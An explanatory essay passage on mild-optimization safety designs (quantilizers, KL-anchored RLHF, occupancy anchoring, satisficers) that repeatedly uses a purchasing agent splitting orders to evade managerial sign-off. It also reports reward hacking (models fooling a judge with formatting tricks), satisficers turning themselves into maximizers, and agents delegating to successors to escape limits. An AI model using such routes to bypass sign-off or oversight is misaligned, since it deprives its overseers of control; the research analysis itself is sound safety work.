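The theorems take the base distribution as given, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted one would come from. Weighting all plans equally does not help the purchasing agent, since nine of its ten good plans split the order. The company's purchasing records are a better source, but they help only if the buyers' actual rate of splitting orders is much lower than the chosen q.

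Checking this takes a lot of data. If auditors examine 30,000 randomly chosen past purchases and find no split orders, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the buyers split fewer than one order in 10,000. With q = 0.01, that limits the agent to splitting at most 1 per cent of its orders. Showing with the same confidence that the buyers' rate is below one in a million would take about three million purchases. Past behaviour is also a guide only if the agent's circumstances resemble those of the buyers, and a model that learns the buyers' behaviour introduces its own errors.

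The cap limits good plans as much as bad ones. Suppose one buyer in 10,000 would think of combining the chair order with another department's to get an honest discount. With q = 0.01, the agent uses that idea at most 1 per cent of the time, however much money it saves. A quantilizer can do the job as well as people do on their best days, but it can't reliably produce a plan that people would almost never think of.

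### A maximizer with a few bits of output

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is little more than a constrained maximizer, because a q-quantilizer achieves about as much utility as a maximizer that has to describe its strategy in log₂(1/q) bits. For q = 1/1,024, the limit is ten bits.

The critics argue that a maximizer limited to ten bits of output and a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 do about equally well. Ten bits can distinguish only 1,024 strategies. If the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, the best of these has a base probability of roughly 1/1,024, so the quantilizer does about as well as the maximizer. Conversely, a fixed pseudo-random generator can produce a numbered list of strategies drawn from the base distribution. About one in 1,024 of them belongs to the top 1/1,024, so roughly ten bits are enough to pick one out, and the maximizer does about as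 well as the quantilizer. The critics conclude that if limiting an AI's output is not a satisfactory way to make it safe, quantilizing isn't either.

But the equivalence is about utility, while the case for quantilizers rests on hidden cost. Two agents that save the same amount may split orders at very different rates. The first half of the argument also requires a base distribution that favours short descriptions, and human behaviour may not favour them. "Split the order" is a very short instruction, but buyers might follow it only one time in a million.

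The equivalence also holds only up to a constant number of bits. That may matter little for utility, but ten extra bits multiply the cap on hidden harm by 1,024. The critics are right that random selection does not make a quantilizer safe. With q at one in a million, a quantilizer can single out any top-ranked plan with a base probability of one in a million, so its safety has to come from a base distribution in which harmful plans are much rarer than that.

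### Building and using a quantilizer

For moderate values of q, a developer can train a model to imitate people, draw plans from it and discard all but the best. As q shrinks, the agent has to evaluate more plans for each one it keeps, from about 100 at q = 0.01 to about a million at q = 0.000001. Estimating the savings from even one plan may take a lot of work.

An agent with such a small q would need to search for good plans directly, and it is less clear how to train one to do that while respecting the cap. One suggestion is to train a second system to bet on whether a plan came from the agent or from the base distribution. The agent would lose whenever it made some recognizable kind of plan much too common. This would protect only against the kinds of harm that the second system could learn to recognize.

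*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) gives an efficient algorithm for a related design in environments with finitely many states, and concludes that quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The result assumes that the designers can write down the environment, which is rarely possible when it includes a company's suppliers and managers. In a reply to readers of a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, one of the people who wrote a proposal for risk-averse AI calls training a quantilizer an open problem. The wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the idea as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

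Lost performance may be the larger obstacle. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses Taylor's proposal among methods that limit how strongly an AI system optimizes. These methods assume that finding a way to exploit a reward takes more optimization than doing the task properly. The paper says they are unlikely to be worth the lost performance, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where no harm is likely. This loss is serious for a company that wants an agent to find discounts no buyer has thought of, but matters much less to one that would be satisfied if the agent bought chairs as well as its best buyers do.

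## Policies anchored to an imitator

Training a quantilizer with a very small q is an open problem, but developers of language models routinely train something similar. They start with a model that imitates human writing, train it to earn reward, and penalize it for behaving too differently from the original model. An agent built this way follows an imitation-anchored policy. For the purchasing agent, the imitator would be a model of the company's buyers, and the reward would be the money saved.

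The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, a language model that maximizes this score alone may exploit errors in the reward model, so RLHF typically maximizes

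average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ imitator)

The KL divergence between two policies is the average log-ratio of the probabilities they give to the actions the first one takes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If every action the agent takes is e (about 2.7) times as probable under its own policy as under the imitator's, the divergence is 1 nat. The setting β is the penalty for each nat.

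### Small gains under a penalty

Suppose the imitator splits one order in a million and otherwise asks for sign-off. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion models, gives a formula for the policy that does best under a KL penalty. For the purchasing agent, it becomes

odds of splitting = imitator's odds of splitting × e^(g/β)

| Gain from splitting | Probability of splitting, β = 1 | Probability of splitting, β = 0.1 |
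|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.001 in a million | 1.01 in a million |
| 1 | 2.7 in a million | 2.2% |
| 1.4 | 4.1 in a million | 55% |
| 14 | 55% | almost 100% |

Maximizers and quantilizers respond only to how the plans rank, whereas a gain of 0.001 has almost no effect on this policy. If b is the imitator's probability of splitting, the agent splits about half the time once the gain reaches β × ln(1/b), which is 13.8β in this example. The gain required therefore depends on how unlikely the imitator is to split as well as on β. If the imitator were equally likely to split or ask, the policy would reduce to Boltzmann choice at temperature β, and the agent would split more than half the time for any positive gain.

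It also depends on β staying fixed. Developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso point out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Suppose the target is 1 nat and splitting is the only way to do better than the imitator. The agent will then use the full nat of divergence for splitting, whether splitting gains it 1 or 0.001.

### What a nat permits

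If the imitator splits with probability b and the agent with probability p, the divergence is at least

p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))

and exactly that if the agent leaves the relative odds of its other plans unchanged. With b at one in a million and p at 0.095, the first term is 1.09 and the second is −0.09. A budget of 1 nat therefore lets the agent split about 9.5 per cent of its orders. A budget of 10 nats permits about 76 per cent, and 13.8 nats permits splitting every time.

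At 9.5 per cent, the agent splits 95,000 times as often as the imitator. The logarithm of 95,000 is only 11.5, and the agent splits fewer than one order in ten, so the average log-ratio stays within 1 nat. A quantilizer caps the ratio for every plan separately. A cap of e keeps every log-ratio at or below 1 and the probability of splitting below 3 in a million. A limit on the average ratio, which the χ² divergence measures, falls between these two limits in strictness.

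| Limit | On the largest ratio | On the average ratio | On the average log-ratio (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e (1 nat) | 0.0003% | 0.13% | 9.5% |
| e¹⁰ (10 nats) | 2.2% | 15% | 76% |

Total variation distance is a still weaker safeguard. It measures how much probability the agent moves from some actions to others, regardless of how rare those actions were. A limit of 0.1 lets the agent split 10 per cent of its orders even if the imitator never splits any. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that only optimal actions gain probability under such a limit. Any probability the agent moved to a second-best action could go to the best one instead, earning more without increasing the distance. The purchasing agent would therefore take 10 percentage points from its worst plans and put them all on splitting, even though honest haggling saves only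 1 less. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out actions the imitator would never take, because they would make the divergence infinite.

### The buyers and the model of the buyers

The company trusts its buyers but anchors the agent to a model of them. Suppose the buyers never split an order, and the model gives splitting a probability of 0.5 per cent because its training data included too few orders to rule splitting out. By the usual standard this is a good model, since KL(buyers ‖ model) is only 0.005 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it. But the agent splits one order in 200, which the buyers never do, so KL(agent ‖ buyers) is infinite.

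Cohen and colleagues use a case like this to show that an agent can be close to the imitator without being close to the person it imitates. Standard training penalizes an imitator heavily for giving too little probability to something people do, but only lightly for giving a little probability to something they never do.

More records would reduce the 0.5 per cent for ordinary orders. The main theorem of the paper concerns situations that are new, where more records help very little. It assumes an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction. The imitator considers every computer program that might describe the buyers' behaviour. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simple explanations count for more, and the imitator then reweights the programs by how well they predicted the records. Its own prediction is their weighted average. The argument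 goes as follows:

1. Choose an event that has never happened in the records and is easy to describe, such as the company's first order in Danish kroner.
2. For each program, write a twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens. After that, the twin predicts that the buyers will do whatever earns close to the maximum reward.
3. The twin needs only Δ extra bits, to describe the event, the utility function and the level of reward to aim for, plus a constant for the search procedure. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
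4. Until the event happens, the twin and the original make identical predictions. The records can't favour either, so the ratio between their weights stays the same however long the records are.
5. When the first order in kroner arrives, the twins hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The agent can therefore pursue near-maximal reward from then on at a total cost of at most Δ × ln 2, or about 0.69Δ nats.

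The imitator is right to be uncertain about what the buyers would do with kroner, because it has never seen them handle any. A problem arises when a reward-seeking agent picks out the one possibility that suits it. Most of the penalty for switching comes at the start, because once the agent has begun to act as the twins predict, the imitator assigns more probability to further actions of that kind.

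Cohen and colleagues also prove that extra records raise the safe budget extremely slowly. The simplest event that has yet to happen becomes harder to describe over time, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

How much this matters in practice depends on Δ. Cohen and colleagues call the constant small because it covers only a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements, but they give no figure. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the switch could require up to 693 nats, and a lifetime limit of 10 nats might well prevent it. But a company that allowed 0.01 nats per order would have allowed 1,000 nats after 100,000 orders. If the limit applied only to the total, the agent could imitate the buyers faithfully until the first order in kroner,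 then use the accumulated allowance to switch.

### An experiment with a silent teacher

Real language models are not Solomonoff inductors, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether a trained agent could exploit one in a similar way. They had the agent continue a conversation as a teacher, while the base version of the language model Mixtral-8x7B replied as the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment model rated the reply. Mixtral was also the imitator they anchored the agent to.

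At first they applied a fixed penalty per nat, as RLHF usually does. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, it ignored the penalty, and with a higher penalty it never learned anything. This is roughly what the exponential formula predicts. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a set budget for the whole conversation of 256 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

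The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silence takes up so little space that many exchanges fit into one conversation. These agents used much of their budget on the first few empty replies. Further silence used very little, because Mixtral by then assigned it a high probability. They also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. A budget of 10 nats was too small to keep the conversation silent throughout, but the agents with that budget used nearly all of it trying.

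GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator against 10-nat agent | 84.7% to 15.3% | 71.0% to 29.0% |
| Imitator against 20-nat agent | 88.7% to 11.3% | 96.0% to 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% to 17.7% | 85.7% to 14.3% |

Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the budget left empty replies about as frequent with 10 nats and made them more frequent with 20, even though it lowered the divergence per token. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

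They also argue that the agents' behaviour was further from people's than from Mixtral's. A behaviour that costs 10 nats has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the imitator. They doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just apologized for being a bother. They did not check the training data, but their guess is plausible.

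The experiment supports only part of the theorem's argument. It shows an agent using a small budget to turn an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It does not confirm that policies with near-maximal reward are generally simple, because silence is simple whatever reward it earns. Cohen and colleagues say that both Mixtral and their training process were too weak to produce the failure the theorem describes. The agent also had no restriction to get around, so the experiment is evidence about how well the anchor constrains an agent's behaviour, not about how often an anchored agent breaks rules.

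### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose anchoring the agent to a more pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda described in 2022. This imitator keeps every hypothesis about the buyers that is still reasonably likely. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns to it.

Suppose two hypotheses remain. Under the first, the buyers always ask for sign-off. Under the second, they ask for sign-off 98 per cent of the time and split the order 2 per cent of the time. The pessimistic imitator asks for sign-off 98 per cent of the time and never splits the order. The remaining 2 per cent of the time, it asks a person what to do.

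If the true hypothesis is among those it keeps, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the buyers do. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the buyers, and if the buyers never split orders, neither does the agent. The designers use a setting, α, to control how many hypotheses the imitator keeps. To keep the true hypothesis in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, they must set α below δ times that hypothesis's initial weight. They don't know that weight, so they would have to choose a very small α, which makes the imitator keep more hypotheses and ask for help more often.

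The agent should need help less often over time. The 2022 paper proved that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking for help, taken over infinitely many steps, is finite. An agent that asked on its nth order with probability 1/√n would meet this condition and would still ask about 200 times in its first 10,000 orders.

A greater obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute this imitator, even approximately, for a model the size of Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the set of hypotheses, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible. They also accept that staying close to people could limit what a very capable agent achieves. The proposal corrects the model of the buyers but keeps the same measure of closeness, so even if the buyers split only one order in a million, an agent with a budget of 1 nat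 may still split as many as 9.5 per cent of its orders.

### Anchoring where the agent ends up

An agent can reach unusual situations through a series of fairly ordinary actions. Suppose that after any order, the buyers place a small follow-up order 10 per cent of the time. An agent that does so 30 per cent of the time diverges from them by only 0.15 nats per step. But it places three follow-up orders in a row 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for the buyers. Splitting a purchase this way may be a means of avoiding sign-off.

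In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) therefore anchor an agent's occupancy measure, the distribution of the situations it visits and the actions it takes in them. One of their test environments simulates a patient with diabetes, and the agent's reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step looks similar to it if one compares only their actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range, and the occupancy measure reflects this.

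They assume that the proxy reward, which the agent optimizes, has a correlation of r with the true reward under the base policy. They then prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where both gains are relative to the base policy and in standard deviations, and χ² is the divergence between the occupancy measures. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the agent strays further for a proxy gain of 1.5 and a χ² of 9, the formula gives −0.375, so it no longer rules out a loss. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide a general guarantee of this kind.

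The next table gives the true reward in their experiments, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five runs.

| Environment | Base policy | No anchor | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
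| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Without an anchor, the agent did much worse than the base policy in every environment. In the traffic simulation, where the proxy was average speed, its cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway could move freely. Anchoring the actions prevented these disasters, but brought almost no improvement on the base policy for the pandemic and none for glucose. Anchoring both situations and actions did better in all four environments. (Anchoring situations alone did not always help. With χ², it was worse than anchoring actions in the traffic simulation.)

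These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, which designers could find only by measuring the true reward. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the occupancy methods also worked well over a wider range of strengths.

The two kinds of anchor are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, so the distinction matters mainly for agents that take many steps. In a single-answer RLHF test, the trained policy scored 16.94 with a χ² penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty, and 9.16 with no anchor. The base policy scored 16.37.

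The correlation r may be hard to estimate when the harm is rare. Suppose savings have a standard deviation of 10, and a split order does 50,000 in hidden damage but happens once in a million orders. The damage then contributes most of the variance in the true reward, and r is about 0.2. A company that checked 10,000 orders would probably find no splits and conclude that r was 1. It would then apply no penalty, because the penalty strength given by the theorem is proportional to √(1 − r²).

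### Rare and enormous errors

Because KL divergence is an average, an agent can also exploit errors that are extremely rare and extremely large. Suppose an accounting fault sometimes credits the purchasing agent with savings it has not made, and the chance that a false credit exceeds t is 1/t². The average false credit is then 2. If the agent raises the chance of a credit above 1,000 from one in a million to 1 per cent, the average rises to about 22, while the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. If the agent instead makes credits above 1,000,000 occur once in 100,000 orders, the average is again about 22, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats.

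This works because the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, an agent can reach any average reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the imitator. They call this catastrophic Goodhart because the agent's score can rise without limit while its true performance is no better than the imitator's. If the chance of a credit above t were e^(−t) instead, both of the agent's strategies would require a divergence of about 10 nats, so seeking rarer errors would not reduce it.

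If the damage from purchases also had this heavy-tailed distribution, an agent could raise the average damage from 2 to 22 while diverging from the imitator by 0.08 nats. A quantilizer whose log-probability ratio to the imitator was capped at 0.08 could raise it to at most 2.2, however heavy the tail.

More encouragingly, Kwa and colleagues also show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the KL penalty makes the true value rise without limit, provided that the true value is also light-tailed and has no upper bound. Both conditions on the errors matter. In one of their examples, the errors average zero at every level of true value, but only mediocre outcomes have any error, so selecting the highest scores selects mediocre outcomes with large positive errors.

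To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each, and used one to score another 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most of the scores were roughly normal, which suggests light tails, although one set was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that got misleadingly high scores from the larger model. An agent that used the best of these 1 per cent of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and raise its average score by only about 0.02. They found no sign of the catastrophic case, but they could search only a tiny part of the possible strings.

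Other researchers had already found that training a language model against a reward model for too long makes it worse, even though the reward model's errors should be harmless if they were independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked. A bounded reward would prevent the catastrophic case, but they warn that a share-trading agent with a bounded reward would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

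### Whether developers still use the penalty

A KL penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. *ODIN* (2024) examined language models that had learned to write longer answers because the reward model favoured length. A stronger KL penalty kept the answers shorter, but the model stayed closer to its starting point and won fewer comparisons.

Many developers have since dropped the penalty for tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. *DAPO* (2025) removed it because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. DAPO's reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, which avoids the errors of a learned reward model. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removing the penalty common practice and reports that doing so did not lead to over-optimization or unstable training.

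In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested both kinds of reward on school mathematics problems. They trained two small language models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. In some runs a program checked the answers, and in others a small language model judged them. The table gives the share of test problems that each trained model actually solved.

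| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 percentage points and made little difference to the larger model's. When a language model judged them, the larger model ended up solving almost nothing without the penalty, but the penalty prevented this collapse. Ackermann and colleagues saw models fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags, even though the judge had been given the correct answer.

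Developers who drop the penalty because a program checks the results should consider what the program leaves out. A program could check exactly whether the chairs arrived and what they cost, but those checks would not cover sign-off. The penalty might then be the only part of the agent's objective that reflects how the company's buyers behave.

Gradient regularization did best in all four rows without anchoring the agent to anything. It penalizes the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes as training adjusts the model's parameters, so it favours solutions where small parameter changes have little effect on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploiting a reward often means finding a sharp peak, such as a precise arrangement of brackets that confuses the judge. They acknowledge that the method could fail, or even encourage exploitation, if the reward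 were wrong over a broad, flat region, though they did not observe this.

Splitting orders may be such a case. Three orders of £900 avoid sign-off, and so do orders of £850, £900 and £950, which save about the same amount. The split doesn't depend on exact amounts, so a preference for flat solutions gives the agent no reason to ask the manager.

Other researchers keep an anchor but loosen it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) replaces the penalty on individual tokens with a constraint on the overall distribution of answers in the reward model's internal representation, to leave more room for useful changes. Another method, reference resets, periodically replaces the imitator with the current version of the agent. Ackermann and colleagues found that this raised the share of a small model's summaries that beat the reference summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent.

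However, resetting the anchor weakens the protection it gives a restriction. Ackermann and colleagues show that the best policy after i rounds is the same as if β had been i times smaller from the start. With a gain of 1 and β = 1, the purchasing agent splits 2.7 orders in a million after the first round. After 14 rounds it splits 55 per cent of them, even though it never moved far from its latest anchor.

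## Repeated decisions, delegation and successor agents

Resetting the anchor lets a series of small, permitted changes add up to a large one. The same can happen with any design that limits each decision separately. A purchasing agent, for example, may place thousands of orders, each within the limit. It may also make a single decision that determines all the later ones, such as handing its work to another program.

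### Slack for a lifetime and slack for each order

Suppose the agent will make 10,000 purchases and gains 1 point each time it splits an order instead of asking for sign-off. If it has a slack of 100 points for all the purchases combined, it can give up at most 100 points, so it can ask for sign-off on at most 100 orders on average and has to split the other 9,900. If it has a slack of only 1 point that renews at each purchase, it can ask for sign-off every time, giving up 10,000 points altogether.

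A lifetime slack set as a percentage gives the agent more room. The best possible total is 10,000 × 101 = 1,010,000, and 1 per cent of that is 10,100, which is enough for the agent to comply on every order.

The gains from splitting may also vary between orders. Suppose splitting gains 0.001 points on each of 9,000 orders and 5 points on each of the other 1,000. With a lifetime slack of 100 points, the agent could give up 9 points to comply on all the small-gain orders and use the remaining 91 to comply on about 18 of the others. It would then comply on 90 per cent of its orders but still split nearly all the large-gain ones. If those are the orders the manager hesitates over, the company would lose the checks it most needs.

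Renewing the slack protects the rule only if the agent judges each purchase separately. Suppose instead that it counts all its future savings and can set up an account on its first day that approves every order automatically. If it would otherwise ask for sign-off 10,000 times, the account gains it 10,000. By the bound for a single decision, an agent with a slack of 1 must set up the account with probability at least 0.9999.

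### How a quantilizer's risk accumulates

Renewal has the opposite effect on a quantilizer, because each new decision lets the agent depart from its base distribution again. With buyers who split one order in a million and q = 0.01, the cap was one split in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent purchases at that rate, the probability of at least one split is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

For the buyers, it is about 1 per cent. If each split does separate damage and the damage adds up, the original guarantee still holds, so the agent's expected hidden cost is at most 100 times the buyers'. But if one split can do permanent damage, such as letting a fraudulent supplier into the company's systems, the 63 per cent matters more than the expected cost.

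Quantilizing limits harm less tightly when the harm takes several steps. Suppose the agent buys chairs in small orders. After each one, the buyers are equally likely to place another small order or to put the rest into a large order and ask for sign-off. After the first small order, they place twenty more in a row about once in a million times. If another small order always saves slightly more, an agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.5 always places one. Each step becomes at most twice as likely, but the whole sequence becomes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. Over n steps, a sequence can become up to 1/qⁿ times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

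### Quantilizing whole policies

One remedy is for the agent to quantilize only once, by ranking complete policies, each of which specifies what to do in every situation, and sampling one from the top fraction q. With q = 0.5, no sequence of orders becomes more than twice as likely. An agent that quantilized at each of twenty steps would need q = 0.966 to give the same guarantee, so it could discard only the worst 3.4 per cent of choices at each step.

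The cost is lower performance. The table assumes twenty independent purchases, with the buyers' savings on each spread evenly between 0 and 100.

| Method | Average saving per purchase | Most that a sequence's probability can grow |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the buyers | 50 | 1 time |
| Quantilize each purchase, q = 0.966 | 52 | 2 times |
| Quantilize the whole policy, q = 0.5 | 55 | 2 times |
| Quantilize the whole policy, q = 0.01 | 67 | 100 times |
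| Quantilize each purchase, q = 0.5 | 75 | 1,048,576 times |

Buyers rarely make twenty good purchases in a row, so a policy that does well every time has a tiny base probability. Arbital raises this as a general drawback of quantilizers, which will tend to fall short of good long-run outcomes if those are very improbable as things stand.

Kosoy's quantilal control, the related design with an efficient algorithm, limits the harm over many steps by assuming more about its form. It applies to a Markov decision process, an environment with a set of states in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Each state carries an unknown penalty that is never negative, and the total harm is a sum of these penalties in which later ones count for less. The designers assume that the buyers' average penalty is at most 1. The agent then maximizes

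expected reward − η × largest ratio of (agent's time in a state) to (buyers' time in it)

where η converts penalties into points of reward, and time in a state is discounted in the same way as reward. The ratio appears because, in the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state that the agent has made most over-represented.

Suppose η = 0.05 and the buyers spend 0.01 per cent of their time in a state where an order has just bypassed the manager. If the agent spends 1 per cent of its time there, the ratio is 100 and the deduction is 5 points. Kosoy proved that some best policy depends only on the current state and the date, or on the state alone if the discount rate is constant. This agent may have to randomize, whereas an ordinary maximizer in such an environment never needs to.

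The protection depends on what the states record. If they include the number of small orders already placed, the buyers almost never reach a twentieth small order, so the ratio is enormous and the deduction rules out the sequence. If they record only the size of the latest order, the buyers spend half their time in the "small order" state and the agent spends all its time there, so the ratio is only 2 and the deduction is 0.1.

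### Why a satisficer may become a maximizer

Stuart Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a self-improving satisficer has a very easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximizer:

1. A maximizer gets at least as much expected utility as a satisficer would in the same position, unless other agents penalize it for being a maximizer.
2. If the satisficer has a strategy that reaches its threshold, it can therefore also reach the threshold by becoming a maximizer and letting the maximizer do the work.
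3. If the strategy is complicated and the change is simple, the change is the easier way.

He concluded that, without very well-designed rules against this, we should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

Suppose the purchasing agent has a threshold of 96. Asking the manager involves writing a justification and is worth 100. Handing the order to a program that maximizes savings takes one line of code and is worth 101. Both plans exceed the threshold, so the agent may choose either.

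Concluding that the agent will delegate, rather than that it may, requires a further assumption about how it chooses. An agent that takes the first acceptable plan it finds may well delegate, because delegating is the easy plan. But an agent that picks at random delegates only as often as delegating plans appear among its options. Readers of the post also objected that a satisficer already above its threshold gains nothing by changing. Armstrong replied that remaining a satisficer might not be enough to reach the threshold.

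A reader called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to meet her own standard. Sally, a game-show contestant, needs an expected 9 paperclips. She gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns them down. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so she expects only (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. As a maximizer she would refuse the 9 to get 10, so she would expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

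Sally's difficulty comes from applying the threshold again after the coin toss. If she chose a whole strategy in advance, she could plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting herself. She would still act like a maximizer in this game, because only the maximizing strategy reaches the threshold. In a game with several acceptable strategies, her rule for choosing among them would affect what she did. Setting the threshold safely below what honest purchasing achieves would also give her less reason to rewrite herself.

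Armstrong pointed out that an agent required to stay above its threshold at all times could blind itself or switch itself off once it was satisfied, because its expected utility cannot fall if it receives no new information. For example, a purchasing agent that expected to save 97 might stop reading its suppliers' emails.

### Banning maximizers

Designers could prevent the agent from changing its own code, but it could still build a separate maximizer. A broader ban on adding optimization is hard to write because it is unclear what counts. Arbital observes that even setting a thermostat forces part of the environment into a chosen state. Many steps in an agent's reasoning could also take the highest-ranked option as easily as a random good one. A spreadsheet that sorts suppliers by price and orders from the cheapest is a small maximizer that a company would probably find useful.

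A successor can also do harm without maximizing anything. One reader of Armstrong's post gave the example of a self-replicating machine that makes paperclips. In the company's case, a simple script that splits every order above £1,000 would get around the sign-off rule for as long as it ran.

Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A way of choosing is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it would approve of continuing to use it, and reflectively stable if the agent would also reject the alternatives. A satisficer with a threshold of 96 can approve either a satisficing successor that expects to save 100 or a maximizing successor that expects to save 101. The maximizer would not approve changing back if that lowered its expected utility.

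This asymmetry makes maximizers more likely over time. If a satisficer has a 5 per cent chance of choosing a maximizing successor at each upgrade, and maximizers never change back, the chance that a maximizer is in charge after twenty upgrades is 64 per cent.

Arbital suggests counting a successor's optimization as part of the agent's own plan. Building a second agent that optimizes hard would then fail the standard of mildness, however little effort it took, while building an equally mild agent might pass. Similarly, if an agent uses its slack to favour compliance, its compliance score has to cover orders placed by anything it sets up. If the score covers only orders the agent places itself, a plan that delegates the chair order to a maximizer scores no worse than asking the manager.

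### A satisficer with two limits

In 2017, Armstrong described a doubly bounded satisficer, which needs its expected utility to lie between a lower and an upper limit and does not generally become a maximizer. A reader of the 2011 post had suggested a similar agent that wants to expect more than 8 but fewer than 11 paperclips. This agent would strictly prefer to remain as it is, because a maximizer would push the expected number too high.

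With a lower limit of 96 and an upper limit of 100.5, the purchasing agent can accept the honest plan at 100, but not the splitting plan at 101 or a maximizing successor that would choose that plan. The upper limit removes the general argument for delegation, because a successor can now be too good at the task.

But the limits don't cover sign-off. The agent could let a maximizer split the order and then waste 1 point on unnecessarily fast delivery, bringing the total back to 100. If the best way to split the order saved only 100.4, the agent could let the maximizer split it without needing to waste anything.

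### Delegation by a quantilizer

MIRI presents Taylor's design, the quantilizer, as a possible answer to the successor problem. Maximizing can be an effective way to satisfice, but not necessarily to quantilize. If delegating to a maximizer is very unusual under the base distribution, a quantilizer will avoid it even if the maximizer would produce more expected utility.

"Avoid" is a little strong, because delegating to a maximizing successor would rank at or near the top, so its probability would rise by the full factor of 1/q. If buyers would hand one purchase in a million to such a program, an agent with q = 0.01 does so for at most one in 10,000. That is good protection for a single purchase, but one delegation is enough if the successor takes over all later orders. At the maximum rate, the chance that the agent has delegated within 10,000 purchases is again about 63 per cent.

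The reply fails if delegation is common. Suppose 1 per cent of buyers already leave their purchasing to software that finds the cheapest deal by any means. An agent with q = 0.01 that ranks this option highest will always delegate. The base distribution also has to distinguish between kinds of successor. If buyers are equally likely to set up a quantilizer or a maximizer, only the utility function separates the two, and it ranks the maximizer higher.

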